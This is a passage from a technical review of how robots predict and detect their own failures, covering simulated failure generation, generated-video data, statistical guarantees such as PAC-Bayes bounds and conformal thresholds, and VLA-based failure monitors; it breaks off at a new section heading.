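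All the large figures come from the same simulator that supplied the training trials. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, earlier checked a similar model against real stacks, with 180 trials on each of two robots, and it was 70% accurate. They chose positions where the simulation was most likely to be wrong and left out offsets above 2 cm, so accuracy over a random mix of positions might well be higher. Still, that much disagreement is a reason not to expect a real robot to avoid 97% of its failures.

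### Spoiling movements that would have worked

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) varies the action itself, rather than where it begins, as the cube simulations did. In its simulator, a motion planner completes a task by moving the arm through a series of poses, for example above a cube, down to it, and up again. FailSafe shifts or rotates one of these poses, or freezes the arm for a while. If the task then fails, the system stores the images and the type of error.

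FailSafe also looks for a way to recover. It uses the difference between a pose from the spoiled movement and one from the good movement as a candidate correction. The simulator replays the run with the correction added, and FailSafe keeps the correction only if the task now succeeds. Three tasks with cubes produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections, and the researchers added about 56,000 examples without failures.

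They then trained a vision-language model on this collection. While a VLA controls the arm, the model checks recent images every ten steps for signs of failure. If it finds any, it outputs a corrective movement, which the arm executes before the VLA resumes control.

An earlier system, AHA, also used a vision-language model trained on simulated runs with altered poses. According to Lin and colleagues, AHA detects failures and explains them in words, but it doesn't output movements that a robot can carry out; an instruction such as "move left" doesn't specify how far to move.

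To test the model on unseen objects, the researchers replaced the cubes with a sphere and a charger. Average success across three tasks rose from 53.3% with the VLA alone to 70.7% with the model's help. The gains ranged from 12 percentage points for picking up the charger to 24 for picking up the sphere. The model also raised success at stacking cubes from 56% to 76% on a type of arm it hadn't trained on. All these tests took place in simulation.

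Lin and colleagues attribute the result on new objects to similar patterns of failure across tasks. That is plausible, since a gripper two centimetres to the left of a sphere looks much like one two centimetres to the left of a cube. If so, the model was seeing familiar errors with new objects. A sphere can also roll away after a light touch, and the test doesn't show whether the model would recognise that, because the researchers measured only how often the task succeeded. They acknowledge that FailSafe handles movement errors but can't yet correct errors involving the object.

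FailSafe also tested failure recognition directly on new simulated runs of the original cube tasks. Its model correctly separated failures from successes in 91% of 1,712 cases, compared with 70% for GPT-4o and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, two general-purpose models. A third model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no failure" every time and was right in 24% of cases. Always answering "failure" would therefore have been right in about 76% of cases, more than GPT-4o or Gemini but less than FailSafe's model. FailSafe's model also identified the type of error in 84% of cases, compared with less than 20% for GPT-4o and Gemini, though it had been trained on those same error types.

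### What a simulator leaves out

Random changes mostly produce common failures, so Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, search for rarer ones. In one simulated task, an arm has to push an object out of the way without knocking it over. They look for plausible but damaging combinations of seven numbers that describe the object's friction and inertia, along with measurement errors.

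A later version, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, gives each set of conditions φ a weight proportional to

p(φ) · exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊)

Here p(φ) is how likely the conditions are, J(φ) is the cost of the resulting run, and J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure. For runs below J*, the bracket is the shortfall. Conditions that just reach J* are weighted by their full probability, while those that fall short by 3 are weighted by only e⁻³ of it, about 5%. The search draws samples according to these weights, which yields a varied set of likely failures, whereas looking only for the highest cost tends to return the same extreme case repeatedly.

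The program then adjusts the policy to cope with the failures it has found. The new policy fails in different situations, so the program alternates between searching for failures and repairing them. Dawson and colleagues warn that developers who don't repeat the search could repair every failure on their list and still have a vulnerable robot. They report that their method made a policy that relies on a camera up to five times safer in hardware experiments.

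Even a thorough search is limited to the variables and physics that someone programmed. If the object has a loose lid that slides off when the arm pushes it, no setting of the seven numbers will reveal that. The main objection to simulated experience is that a simulator produces only the failures it can represent, however long it runs, and the ones it misses can be quite ordinary.

*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) measured how many failures a simulator can miss. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target using a policy trained in simulation. In the simulator, the pusher is a disc that moves freely across a plane. The real pusher sits at the end of an arm with a limited reach, so the robot fails from some starting positions that work in simulation. A predictor trained only on simulated runs predicted 11% of the real failures.

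To correct it, the researchers limited themselves to 20 real trials. They had already simulated runs from 900 starting positions, with different amounts of noise. They ran the first ten real trials from positions where the simulator predicted no failure, choosing ones that were spread out and from which the block travelled a long way. Then they fitted a Gaussian process to both the simulated and real results. This model assumes that nearby positions carry similar risks, so each real trial also changes the estimates for positions around it. If the block gets stuck near the left edge, the predicted risk rises along that part of the table. The researchers chose the other ten positions one at a time, refitting the model after each trial. Each time, they picked a position that the current model predicted to be safe and that was as far as possible from those already tested.

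On 20 new positions, the corrected predictor caught 89% of the failures, but its accuracy on successful runs fell from 91% to 82%. These percentages are consistent with 9 failures and 11 successes. If those were the counts, the corrected predictor caught eight failures instead of one and raised one more false alarm.

The result was similar for a one-tenth-scale racing car following a wavy path. Its simulator did not model the sideways slip that occurs at high speed. After 30 real trials, the share of failures predicted correctly rose from 36% to 100%, and the predictor still predicted every successful run correctly.

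A few trials were enough here partly because two numbers describe each situation: the block's coordinates on the table, or the car's speed and the width of the path. Twenty trials can cover two dimensions reasonably well, but they would be spread very thinly if the block's weight, shape and surface also varied. The method is also better at finding failures the simulator misses than failures it wrongly predicts. Parashar and colleagues run their real trials where the model predicts success, so they may never test the situations where the simulator wrongly predicts failure.

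### Building trials around a real failure

When a deployed robot fails, the failure can reveal a gap in its simulated experience. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a failure and builds new simulated trials based on it.

Their robot plans with a skill effect model, which predicts how a movement such as a push will change the relations between objects, for instance whether a can will be inside a box. The robot looks for the sequence of movements most likely to achieve the relations it needs, so the model also predicts success. If the model predicts that three cans will still be in a box after the robot moves it, and one falls out, the robot records a failure because the relations it observes don't match the prediction.

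The robot then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the movement. If the simulated can also falls out, the simulator can reproduce the failure and the skill effect model was wrong, so more simulated trials can help. If the can stays in the box, the simulator differs from reality in some way that matters, and the method stops there.

Because of this check, the method only partly answers the objection about missing failures. Starting from a real event ensures that the new trials address a problem the robot has. But the method sets aside failures that its simulator can't represent. It models each object as a simple shape of the right size with a preset friction, so it might well set aside a failure caused by an unusually slippery can.

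For the failures it can handle, the program creates 20 new scenes. Each keeps the relations from before the failure, such as three cans in a box, but moves the objects around. The program then picks movements whose outcome the skill effect model is least sure about, which it measures by entropy. For an outcome with probability p, this is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A simulated trial will usually teach the model more when the movement's predicted chance of success is 0.5 than when it is 0.95, because the outcome is less certain. The entropy of the prediction is 0.69 nats in the first case and 0.20 nats in the second.

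If the program searched for the best scene 20 times independently, it might find nearly the same one each time. To avoid this, it uses Stein variational inference, which adjusts all 20 candidates together, pulling each towards suitable scenes and pushing candidates apart when they get too similar.

The researchers compared the result with several alternatives on a simulated task, organising objects on a table, running 300 trials for each method. The figures below are for the best of the three skill effect models they tried.

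| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original model, 40,000 simulated movements | 11% |
| 20 more movements, not aimed at the failure | 13% |
| 2,000 more movements, not aimed at the failure | 16% |
| Original model, replanning after each failure | 24% |
| Aimed at the failure, each scene improved separately | 45% |
| Aimed at the failure, scenes found by repeated sampling | 53% |
| Aimed at the failure, Fail2Progress | 86% |

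Twenty well-chosen trials helped far more than 2,000 ordinary ones. Replanning helped little, presumably because the robot kept relying on the same wrong predictions. The two weaker methods that targeted the failure also did much better than the untargeted data, so much of the benefit came from knowing what had gone wrong. Fail2Progress added 33 points more by finding a better set of scenes.

In another simulated task, the robot had to transport several objects at once. It succeeded 87% of the time with three objects, 81% with five and 71% with seven, although the training data had no scenes with five or seven objects. From two unfamiliar camera positions, it succeeded 83% and 85% of the time. The method that improved each scene separately fell from 51% with three objects to 18% with seven, so the wider spread of scenes seems to have mattered even more when the situation changed.

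On a real robot, with ten trials for each method and number of objects, Fail2Progress succeeded about 80% of the time. It did worse when the researchers added artificial noise to the robot's three-dimensional images, because the real scenes then no longer matched the reconstructed ones. The method also doesn't account for people moving objects or robot parts wearing out. And because it begins only after a failure, it can help with later variations of a new event but can't prevent the first failure.

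### Replaying failures in generated video

A physics simulator calculates what happens from rules for contact, friction and gravity. A world model learns to predict what the robot will observe after a given action. Many world models produce video, so engineers don't have to describe every object in advance, but the predictions depend on what the model has learned from recordings.

Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, used generated video to expand a small collection of real failures. They had 80 recordings of a two-armed robot picking up reels of electronic components, passing them from one arm to the other and stacking them. In 35 of them, the robot missed the reel, let it slip, or dropped it during the handover. The researchers trained Cosmos, an existing world model, on 66 of the recordings, including both successes and failures. Given an opening image and a sequence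 of robot movements, the model generates about three seconds of video.

The method combines the movement from a recording of a failure with the scene from a recording of a success. In one example, the failed recording shows a reel falling outside a bin, and the successful one shows the robot carrying a blue reel safely. The world model starts from the scene with the blue reel and applies the movement from the failure. In the generated video, the blue reel falls onto the table.

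A movement reused in a new scene doesn't always cause the same failure, or any failure, so vision-language models and human reviewers label each video by what happens in it. The researchers obtained 75 clips of failures from 108 attempts. The intended failure occurred in 69 of the clips, and a different failure occurred in the other six.

They then trained a monitor to recognise failures in progress and tested it on a separate session of real recordings. With real training data alone, the best version caught 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 successful runs. With the 75 generated clips added, it caught 33 and raised no false alarms. Average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, rose from 0.41 to 0.51.

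Santhosh and colleagues rightly call this comparison preliminary. Five extra failures out of 36 could be due to chance. The monitors also trained for different lengths of time and on different numbers of examples of normal operation, and the researchers corrected some test labels after looking at false alarms. Most importantly for novel events, they left out the one test recording whose failure, a reel dropped during transport, didn't fit their categories. The test therefore measures how well the monitor recognises known types of failure in a new session.

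Results on three other tasks were uneven. Adding generated videos raised a small vision-language model's accuracy from 84.4% to 97.0% on putting a can in a drawer, but left it at 58.5% on placing a vial and a test tube in a rack. A larger model improved only slightly on the rack task, catching 48% of failures instead of 43%.

Engineers could also use a world model to predict success before the robot acts. The model would generate a short video of each candidate action, a classifier would rate how each video ends, and the robot would choose the action with the highest rating. The robot could then compare actions it had never tried in that scene. But a world model generates a video for any movement, including movements its recordings don't cover. If the recordings only show a robot lifting reels slowly, a generated video of a sudden jerk may well show the reel staying in the gripper, because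 that is what happened in the recordings. The classifier would then rate the jerk highly.

Researchers have begun to test for this kind of error. Santhosh and colleagues mention MiraBench, which tests world models for optimism bias, broadly a tendency to show things turning out well. They also describe StressDream, a method that steers generated videos towards chosen outcomes, including failures. Steering can reveal a danger that the videos would otherwise have left out, but it doesn't show how often the action would fail.

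Checking the videos by eye doesn't solve the problem either. The FailureGen reviewers checked whether the generated videos looked coherent and kept the original scene, and discarded about 10% of them. A video can pass that check and still show the wrong outcome for the movement. A wrong outcome matters less for a monitor that only has to recognise a falling reel, because the clip shows one even if the real reel would have stayed in the gripper. But a success predictor has to learn which movements make the reel fall, so if it trained on the same clip, it would learn the world model's prediction as if it were the result of a real trial.

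## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

A world model may correctly predict that a reel will stay in the gripper during a sudden jerk, but if no recording contains such a jerk, nothing in the recordings confirms the prediction. Every predictor that learns from trials, real or simulated, has this problem. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for such predictors, but each guarantee depends on an assumption about how new situations relate to the recorded ones.

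### Two worlds with the same records

The robot in the earlier example had tried to pick up only paper and plastic boxes before it faced a grey metal sphere. We can imagine two worlds in which the robot's success rates differ only for metal spheres. Its gripper picks them up 95% of the time in world A and 5% of the time in world B.

The robot's training distribution contains no metal spheres, so any set of recorded trials is equally likely in both worlds. Bayes' rule says how the records should change the odds between the worlds:

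P(A | records) / P(B | records) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(records | A) / P(records | B)]

The last ratio is 1. After a million trials with boxes, the odds are therefore exactly what they were before the first.

A predictor computes its estimate from the records and what its designers built in. Both are the same in the two worlds, so its estimate for the sphere is the same too. The correct value is 0.95 in world A and 0.05 in world B, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them. An estimate of 0.9, for example, would be off by 0.05 in world A and 0.85 in world B. More trials with boxes wouldn't help, but a single attempt at the sphere would, because a success is 19 times as likely in world A as in world B.

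The weakest premise is that both worlds are possible. A gripper that lifts steel cans and rubber balls will hardly drop 95% of steel balls, given what people know about friction and weight. That objection is reasonable, but the knowledge behind it didn't come from the robot's trials. It amounts to an assumption about similarity, which in its simplest form is

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here q is the probability of success, d is the distance between two situations, and L is the most q can change per unit of distance. Suppose a robot stacks cubes successfully 90% of the time when they are 1 cm off centre, and L is 0.1 per centimetre. At 2 cm off centre, it must succeed at least 80% of the time. At 10 cm, the formula allows anything from 0 to 100%.

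The trials can't establish L outside the range they cover. If a robot had only stacked 5 cm cubes at offsets of up to 2 cm, nearly all its stacks would have stood, and its estimate of L from those trials would be tiny. The robot would then confidently predict success at 2.6 cm, just past the point where such cubes topple.

### Good features and confident networks

One reply is that good features measure similarity better than distances in centimetres or pixels do. A network trained on millions of images may represent a metal sphere much as it represents an orange or a billiard ball, so if the robot has picked up other round, smooth things, the sphere isn't really new to it.

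This reply is probably correct for many new objects. The features come from other data, so they add evidence that the robot's own trials lack. But they help only if situations with similar features also have similar success rates, and training a network to tell objects apart in photographs doesn't teach it to produce features with that property. For example, if every recorded mug was empty, a full mug that looks identical will get the same high estimate, and a novelty score based on those features won't flag it either.

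The sphere could also have features far from those of any recorded trial. The prediction then depends on how the network extends its function into a region without data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analysed this for a very common type of network, built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

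A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs change linearly. If an input moves outwards from the origin in a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the network's output for success and its output for failure changes by a fixed amount per unit of distance. The estimated probability of success is

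p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit, the estimated probability of success is 0.73 after 2 units, 0.993 after 10 and 0.99995 after 20. The estimate rises only because the input is further away, not because anything about the object makes success more likely. In another direction, the network might become equally certain of failure. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, provided that no two outputs have exactly the same slopes in the outer region, a condition they consider very weak.

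A common fix for poor calibration is to divide all the outputs by a constant. Confidence then rises more slowly but still approaches 1.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to camera images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The researchers also measured confidence on real and artificial images. One network had learned to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles in small photographs. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.83 on noise. Every answer it could give for the house numbers was wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits was less confident about noise, at 0.46, so the problem varies considerably between networks.

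The researchers then trained the first network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to produce high confidence. Its average confidence fell to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on photographs of other everyday things. An unfamiliar object on a kitchen table looks more like an everyday photograph than like noise, so this training might not help a robot much.

In networks built from radial basis functions, by contrast, units respond less the further an input is from the training examples, so with two possible outcomes the estimate moves back towards 0.5. A robot that only acts on estimates above 0.8 would then leave the sphere alone, which is the safer choice, but its estimate would still be off by 0.45 in both worlds.

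### Reweighting familiar cases

Conditions can also change without any new kind of object appearing. Suppose a robot's records contain 900 trials with prisms, of which 95% succeeded, and 100 trials with cylinders, of which 60% succeeded, for an overall success rate of 91.5%. The robot then receives a delivery in which nine out of ten objects are cylinders. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of success for any given input doesn't.

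The correction is to weight each recorded trial by how much more common its situation is in the new conditions:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Each prism trial gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and each cylinder trial a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted success rate is 63.5%, which is what the robot should expect from the delivery.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues used such weights to correct prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. In a test on measurements of aerofoil noise, their 90% intervals contained the true value only 82.2% of the time after they shifted the mix of test cases. Weighting raised this to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. In practice, engineers would have to estimate the weights, for example from many photographs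 of the new delivery, which don't need success labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar correction for cases where the share of each outcome changes instead.

Weighting makes the data count for less. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For delivering cylinders, this makes the 1,000 recorded trials about as informative as 123 ordinary ones, because the prisms contribute little and the robot has only 100 cylinders to learn from.

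If metal spheres make up 5% of the delivery but none of the training trials, the weight for a sphere is 0.05 divided by zero, which is undefined. Choosing another weight would not help, because the records contain no sphere trial to multiply by it. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that anything that can occur in use also had some chance of occurring in training. Engineers who know the share of spheres can still bound the robot's overall success rate. If the robot succeeds on 63.5% of the rest of the delivery, its overall rate must lie between 60.3% and 65.3%, because its rate on the spheres could be anything from 0% to 100%.

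A tiny training probability is hardly better than zero. If one recorded trial in 10,000 involves a sphere on average, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials include none. Spheres make up 5% of the delivery, so if one does appear in the trials, its weight is 500 (5% divided by 0.01%). That single grasp then makes up about a third of the total weight, rather than 5%.

The correction also fails if the chance of success changes for the same input. When a gripper's finger pads wear smooth, the camera image and the motor command may be the same as before, but more boxes slip.

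### A bound on the predictor's errors

Reweighting corrects an average over past trials. A different kind of result limits how often a trained predictor will be wrong in new environments. Farid and colleagues derived one for their failure predictor from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct":

expected error ≤ training error + √{ [KL + ln(2√N / δ)] / (2N) }

The expected error is the share of new environments in which the predictor will miss a failure or raise a false alarm. N is the number of training environments. The predictor is a probability distribution over networks, and the robot draws one network from it for each environment. Engineers fix an initial distribution, the prior, before using the N environments, and then adjust it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adjusted distribution is from the prior. δ is the chance of drawing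 training environments so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

The square root is a penalty for possible overfitting. With 10,000 environments, a KL of 50 and δ of 0.01, it adds about 5.5 percentage points to the training error. With 100 environments it would add 54 points, and the bound would be useless. Farid and colleagues kept KL small by training the prior on one set of environments and computing the bound on another. Each set had 10,000 simulated environments for the drone and 5,000 for a robot arm that had to pick up mugs.

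The drone flew among randomly placed obstacles, and in a harder version the researchers hid more obstacles behind the ones it could see. The arm used three policies of different quality. The table gives the share of runs that failed, the upper bound on the predictor's error, and the measured errors.

| Task | Failed runs, simulated | Bound on error | Error, simulated | Error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
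| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are tight, always within three percentage points of the error in new simulated environments. They are also low enough to be informative. With the best mug policy, always predicting success would be wrong 12.4% of the time, while the bound guarantees that the trained predictor is wrong at most 8.7% of the time. On the real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures and raised three false alarms. The researchers checked the alarms by repeating the flights with the predictor switched off. In real trials of the middle mug policy, the predictor's error was 13.3%, slightly above its bound, but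 one fewer error would have made it 10%, so 30 trials are too few to tell whether the true error exceeds the bound.

The proof assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. Farid and colleagues call their test environments novel, by which they mean that the predictor hadn't seen those particular arrangements. In the simulator, the mugs came from 50 shapes, with random colours and diameters between 8 and 12 cm. A metal sphere has zero probability under that scheme, so it adds nothing to the average error, and the bound holds equally well in world A and world B. The researchers leave environments from other distributions to future work.

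### An alarm threshold from 19 successful runs

Conformal prediction needs far fewer runs and no recorded failures. Suppose engineers have noted the highest failure score a monitor produced in each of 19 successful runs. They want a threshold that gives a false alarm on at most 10% of successful runs.

Imagine adding one more successful run and sorting all 20 scores. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. The engineers set the threshold at the 18th smallest of the 19 old scores. The new score exceeds it only by landing in 19th or 20th place, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. With n runs and a false-alarm level α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

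k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The argument doesn't require the scores to be any good. Even if the monitor produced random numbers, only 10% of successful runs would cause an alarm, though it would then catch only about 10% of failures too.

Suppose the highest scores in successful runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.90. Then someone dims the lights, which raises every score by 0.3. A successful run now causes a false alarm if its highest score would have been above 0.60 before, so the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%. The old and new runs are no longer exchangeable, because the new ones tend to have higher scores. If dimming the lights lowered every score instead, there would be fewer false alarms, but the monitor would miss more failures.

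The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, even in familiar conditions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bound on misses would require examples of failure. A new kind of failure could produce the same scores as a success, and no threshold based on successes would then detect it.

Small numbers of runs cause further problems. For a false-alarm level of 1%, the formula needs at least 99 runs, because with fewer the threshold would have to lie beyond the highest recorded score. Engineers sometimes leave out the "+1" and take the 90th percentile of the old scores. With ten runs, that is the ninth smallest score, and the chance of a false alarm is 2/11, or 18%, rather than the intended 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a failure monitor that uses an uncorrected percentile, and treats its error level as approximate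 for this reason.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. Farid and colleagues showed in a simple simulated problem that conformal prediction met its target on average while many of the individual predictors did not. About 42% of sets of 19 runs lead to a true false-alarm rate above 10%, and about 8% lead to one above 20%. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for all but a chosen fraction δ of training sets, but it needs far more data.

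### Thresholds that change during a run

A single threshold for a whole run can miss early signs of failure, because scores often rise as a run goes on. If successful runs normally score 0.1 at the start and 0.5 near the end, a score of 0.45 in the first second is suspicious, but a threshold of 0.7 would not flag it.

A conformal band fixes this. Engineers use some of the successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment. For each remaining run, they find the largest departure from that average, then rank these departures as before to get a margin, which they add to the average. If the margin is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.3 at the start to 0.7 near the end, and the early 0.45 triggers an alarm. Because each run is represented by its largest departure, the guarantee covers the whole run. *SAFE* and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) use such bands. *FailureSpot*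 (2026) does too, but it calibrates its band on tasks the monitor has seen and tests it on unseen ones, where exchangeability may not hold.

A simpler method sets a separate alarm threshold at each step, using the 90th percentile of the scores. A successful run then has a 10% chance of an alarm at every step. If a run had 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%. Real scores change gradually, so the rate would be lower, but the method doesn't guarantee a 10% rate over the whole run.

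Römer and colleagues compared all three thresholds. Their monitor scores how unfamiliar the images are and how much the policy's sampled movements vary, and it raises an alarm only when both scores are too high. The figures are averages over five tasks and ten false-alarm levels, from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Guarantee for familiar successes | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
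| One value for the whole run | yes | 59% | 87% |
| Band | yes | 72% | 84% |
| Separate percentile at each step | no | 91% | 65% |

Even with the first two thresholds, false alarms occurred in 13% and 16% of successful runs, more than 10%, the highest of the ten levels. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because most of the test runs involved changes that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as different block sizes or target positions. The two real tasks had only ten successful runs each, too few to guarantee at least nine of the ten levels. The researchers also used the same runs to train one of the scores and to set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate runs. For their main results, they used the threshold that has no guarantee because it did best on a measure that rewards early, correct alarms.

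### Adjusting the threshold after each run

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability altogether. Their method keeps changing the level at which it sets the threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, αₜ is the level in use, and γ is a step size. For a monitor, errₜ would be 1 if successful run t caused a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.0045, which raises the threshold. Each successful run without an alarm raises the level by 0.0005. Nine such runs therefore offset one false alarm, which moves the false alarm rate towards 10%.

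Gibbs and Candès proved that after T cases the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

This guarantee holds however conditions change, even if someone deliberately changes them to cause errors. In tests on share prices, a fixed threshold missed its target by a wide margin for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close.

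The bound takes many runs to become useful, though. With the numbers above, it equals 181/T, so after 181 successful runs it still allows any error rate. Guaranteeing a rate within 10 percentage points of the target takes about 1,800 successful runs. A step size of 0.05 reduces that to about 190, but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

A monitor can also meet its average target with poor alarms. If the level falls below zero, the monitor stops raising alarms, and if it rises above one, it raises an alarm every time. A monitor could therefore meet a 10% target by staying silent for nine runs and interrupting the tenth, whatever the robot was doing. The method also requires finding out whether each alarm was false. If the alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded unless someone repeats it, as Farid and colleagues did with their drone. And because each adjustment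 uses the outcome of a completed run, the method gives no guarantee about the first run in which something new happens.

### When failures are rare

Even without any distribution shift, a record without failures proves less than it seems to. A robot that fails 1% of the time will get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. After 300 successes in a row, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is

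1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that a robot's failure rate is below one in a thousand would require about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even with a rate below that limit, a robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day could still drop about one item a day.

Testing a failure predictor takes even longer, because only failures can show whether it misses any. The drone predictor caught all 11 failures, but a predictor that misses 24% of failures would do that about one time in twenty. Showing that it misses fewer than 10% would require it to catch 29 failures in a row. More reliable robots take longer to produce that many failures, and one that failed once in 1,000 runs would need about 29,000 runs. Farid and colleagues, whose best policy succeeded about 88% of the time, acknowledge that meaningful guarantees for a policy with a 99.9% success rate may require a very large number of samples.

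### The error in the highest score

When a robot uses a predictor to choose between actions, the predictor also tends to overestimate the chosen action's chance of success, even if its errors average zero. Suppose a robot scores 100 candidate actions, each of which would really succeed 80% of the time. The errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Because the actions are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one the predictor overestimated most. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen action scores about 0.93 but still succeeds only 80% of the time.

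With two candidates, as in the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, the winner would score only about 0.83. Pinto and Gupta's robot compared 14,400 scores, but neighbouring grasps look alike and probably share errors, so the scores amount to far fewer independent candidates. When some actions are better than others, choosing the highest score improves the robot's chances, but the score still overstates them. One remedy is to score the winner again with a second predictor trained on separate trials. If its errors are independent of the first predictor's, its average estimate in this example will be 0.80.

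The exaggeration is worse when some candidates are unfamiliar, because the predictor's errors are likely to be larger for those. Suppose ten of the 100 actions are of a kind the robot has never tried. Their true success rate is 60%, and the predictor's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. One of these ten will get the highest score about 40% of the time, even though all the other actions are better. Searching more candidates gives the robot more chances to find such an error.

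A robot that chooses its own actions also breaks an assumption of ordinary reweighting. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard covariate shift requires the new conditions to be independent of the training data. The robot's new conditions depend on its training data, because different trials would have led it to learn different scores and choose different actions. Earlier researchers derived weights for a single round of this feedback, but a robot that keeps retraining on its own choices goes through many rounds.

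Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Failure-aware Policy Learning for Self-assessable Robotics Tasks* that when a safety check rejects the top-scoring action, simply trying the runner-up wastes information, because whatever inflated the first score may have inflated those of similar actions too. In one of their tasks, a robot had to choose where to set an object down so that it could pick it up again differently, and a planning program checked each choice before the robot moved. Trying positions in order of score led to an acceptable choice within five attempts in 81.6% of cases, compared with 89.4% for a policy that took earlier rejections into account. In an image-labelling task, where rejecting one label gives little information about the others, the two methods did equally well.

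## Tests on tasks the monitor was not trained on

A VLA accepts any written instruction, so a user can ask the robot for a task that appears in none of its recorded runs. The conformal guarantee doesn't hold for such a task, because its runs aren't exchangeable with runs of the old ones. Yet a failure monitor would be most useful on new tasks, since VLAs fail at them more often. *SAFE* reports that VLAs succeed in as many as 80–90% of their attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only in 30–60% at new ones. Researchers therefore train a monitor on some tasks and test it on others.

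Researchers build these monitors in two ways. A failure-trained monitor learns from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. A success-only monitor learns what successful runs look like and treats departures from them as warning signs. With a success-only monitor, researchers don't have to collect failures, which can break things, and the monitor doesn't depend on which kinds of failure a dataset includes. But on a new task, nearly everything departs from the recorded runs, even when the robot is doing well.

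### Reading failure from a VLA's internal features

*SAFE* is a failure-trained monitor that uses a VLA's internal features. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the VLA's network produces as it processes the camera images and the instruction. A small network computes a failure score from the features of the last layer, which the VLA then converts into movements.

The researchers first ran π0-FAST, a VLA, on ten simulated tasks and plotted these features in two dimensions, without using the outcomes. Features from failing runs gathered in one area, whatever the task. In one run, the features entered that area only after the robot dropped a pot.

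But the shared area appeared simply because π0-FAST mostly failed these tasks in the same way. Its movements became unstable and the arm wandered out of the camera's view. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake in various positions, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the map showed no clear separation between success and failure.

The researchers tried two small networks. SAFE-MLP looks at one decision at a time and gives it a value v between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

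sₜ = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ

If every value is 0.1, the score after 50 decisions is 5. If the values jump to 0.9 from the 31st decision onwards, the score is 21. Training pushes the total towards its maximum, t, in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones:

L = Σ_failed Σₜ (t − sₜ) + Σ_successful Σₜ sₜ

Each total includes all the values so far, so in a run of 100 decisions the first value counts 100 times in the loss and the last counts once. The loss is therefore lower when values are high from the start of a run that will fail, even if the robot hasn't yet done anything wrong.

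SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network, which carries forward a summary of earlier decisions, so its score can depend on how many times the robot has already missed a grasp. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 and is trained with cross-entropy loss at every decision, using the run's final outcome as the label. Both networks have only one or two layers, to limit overfitting to the training tasks. Training usually takes less than a minute, and computing a score takes less than a millisecond.

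### Seen and unseen tasks

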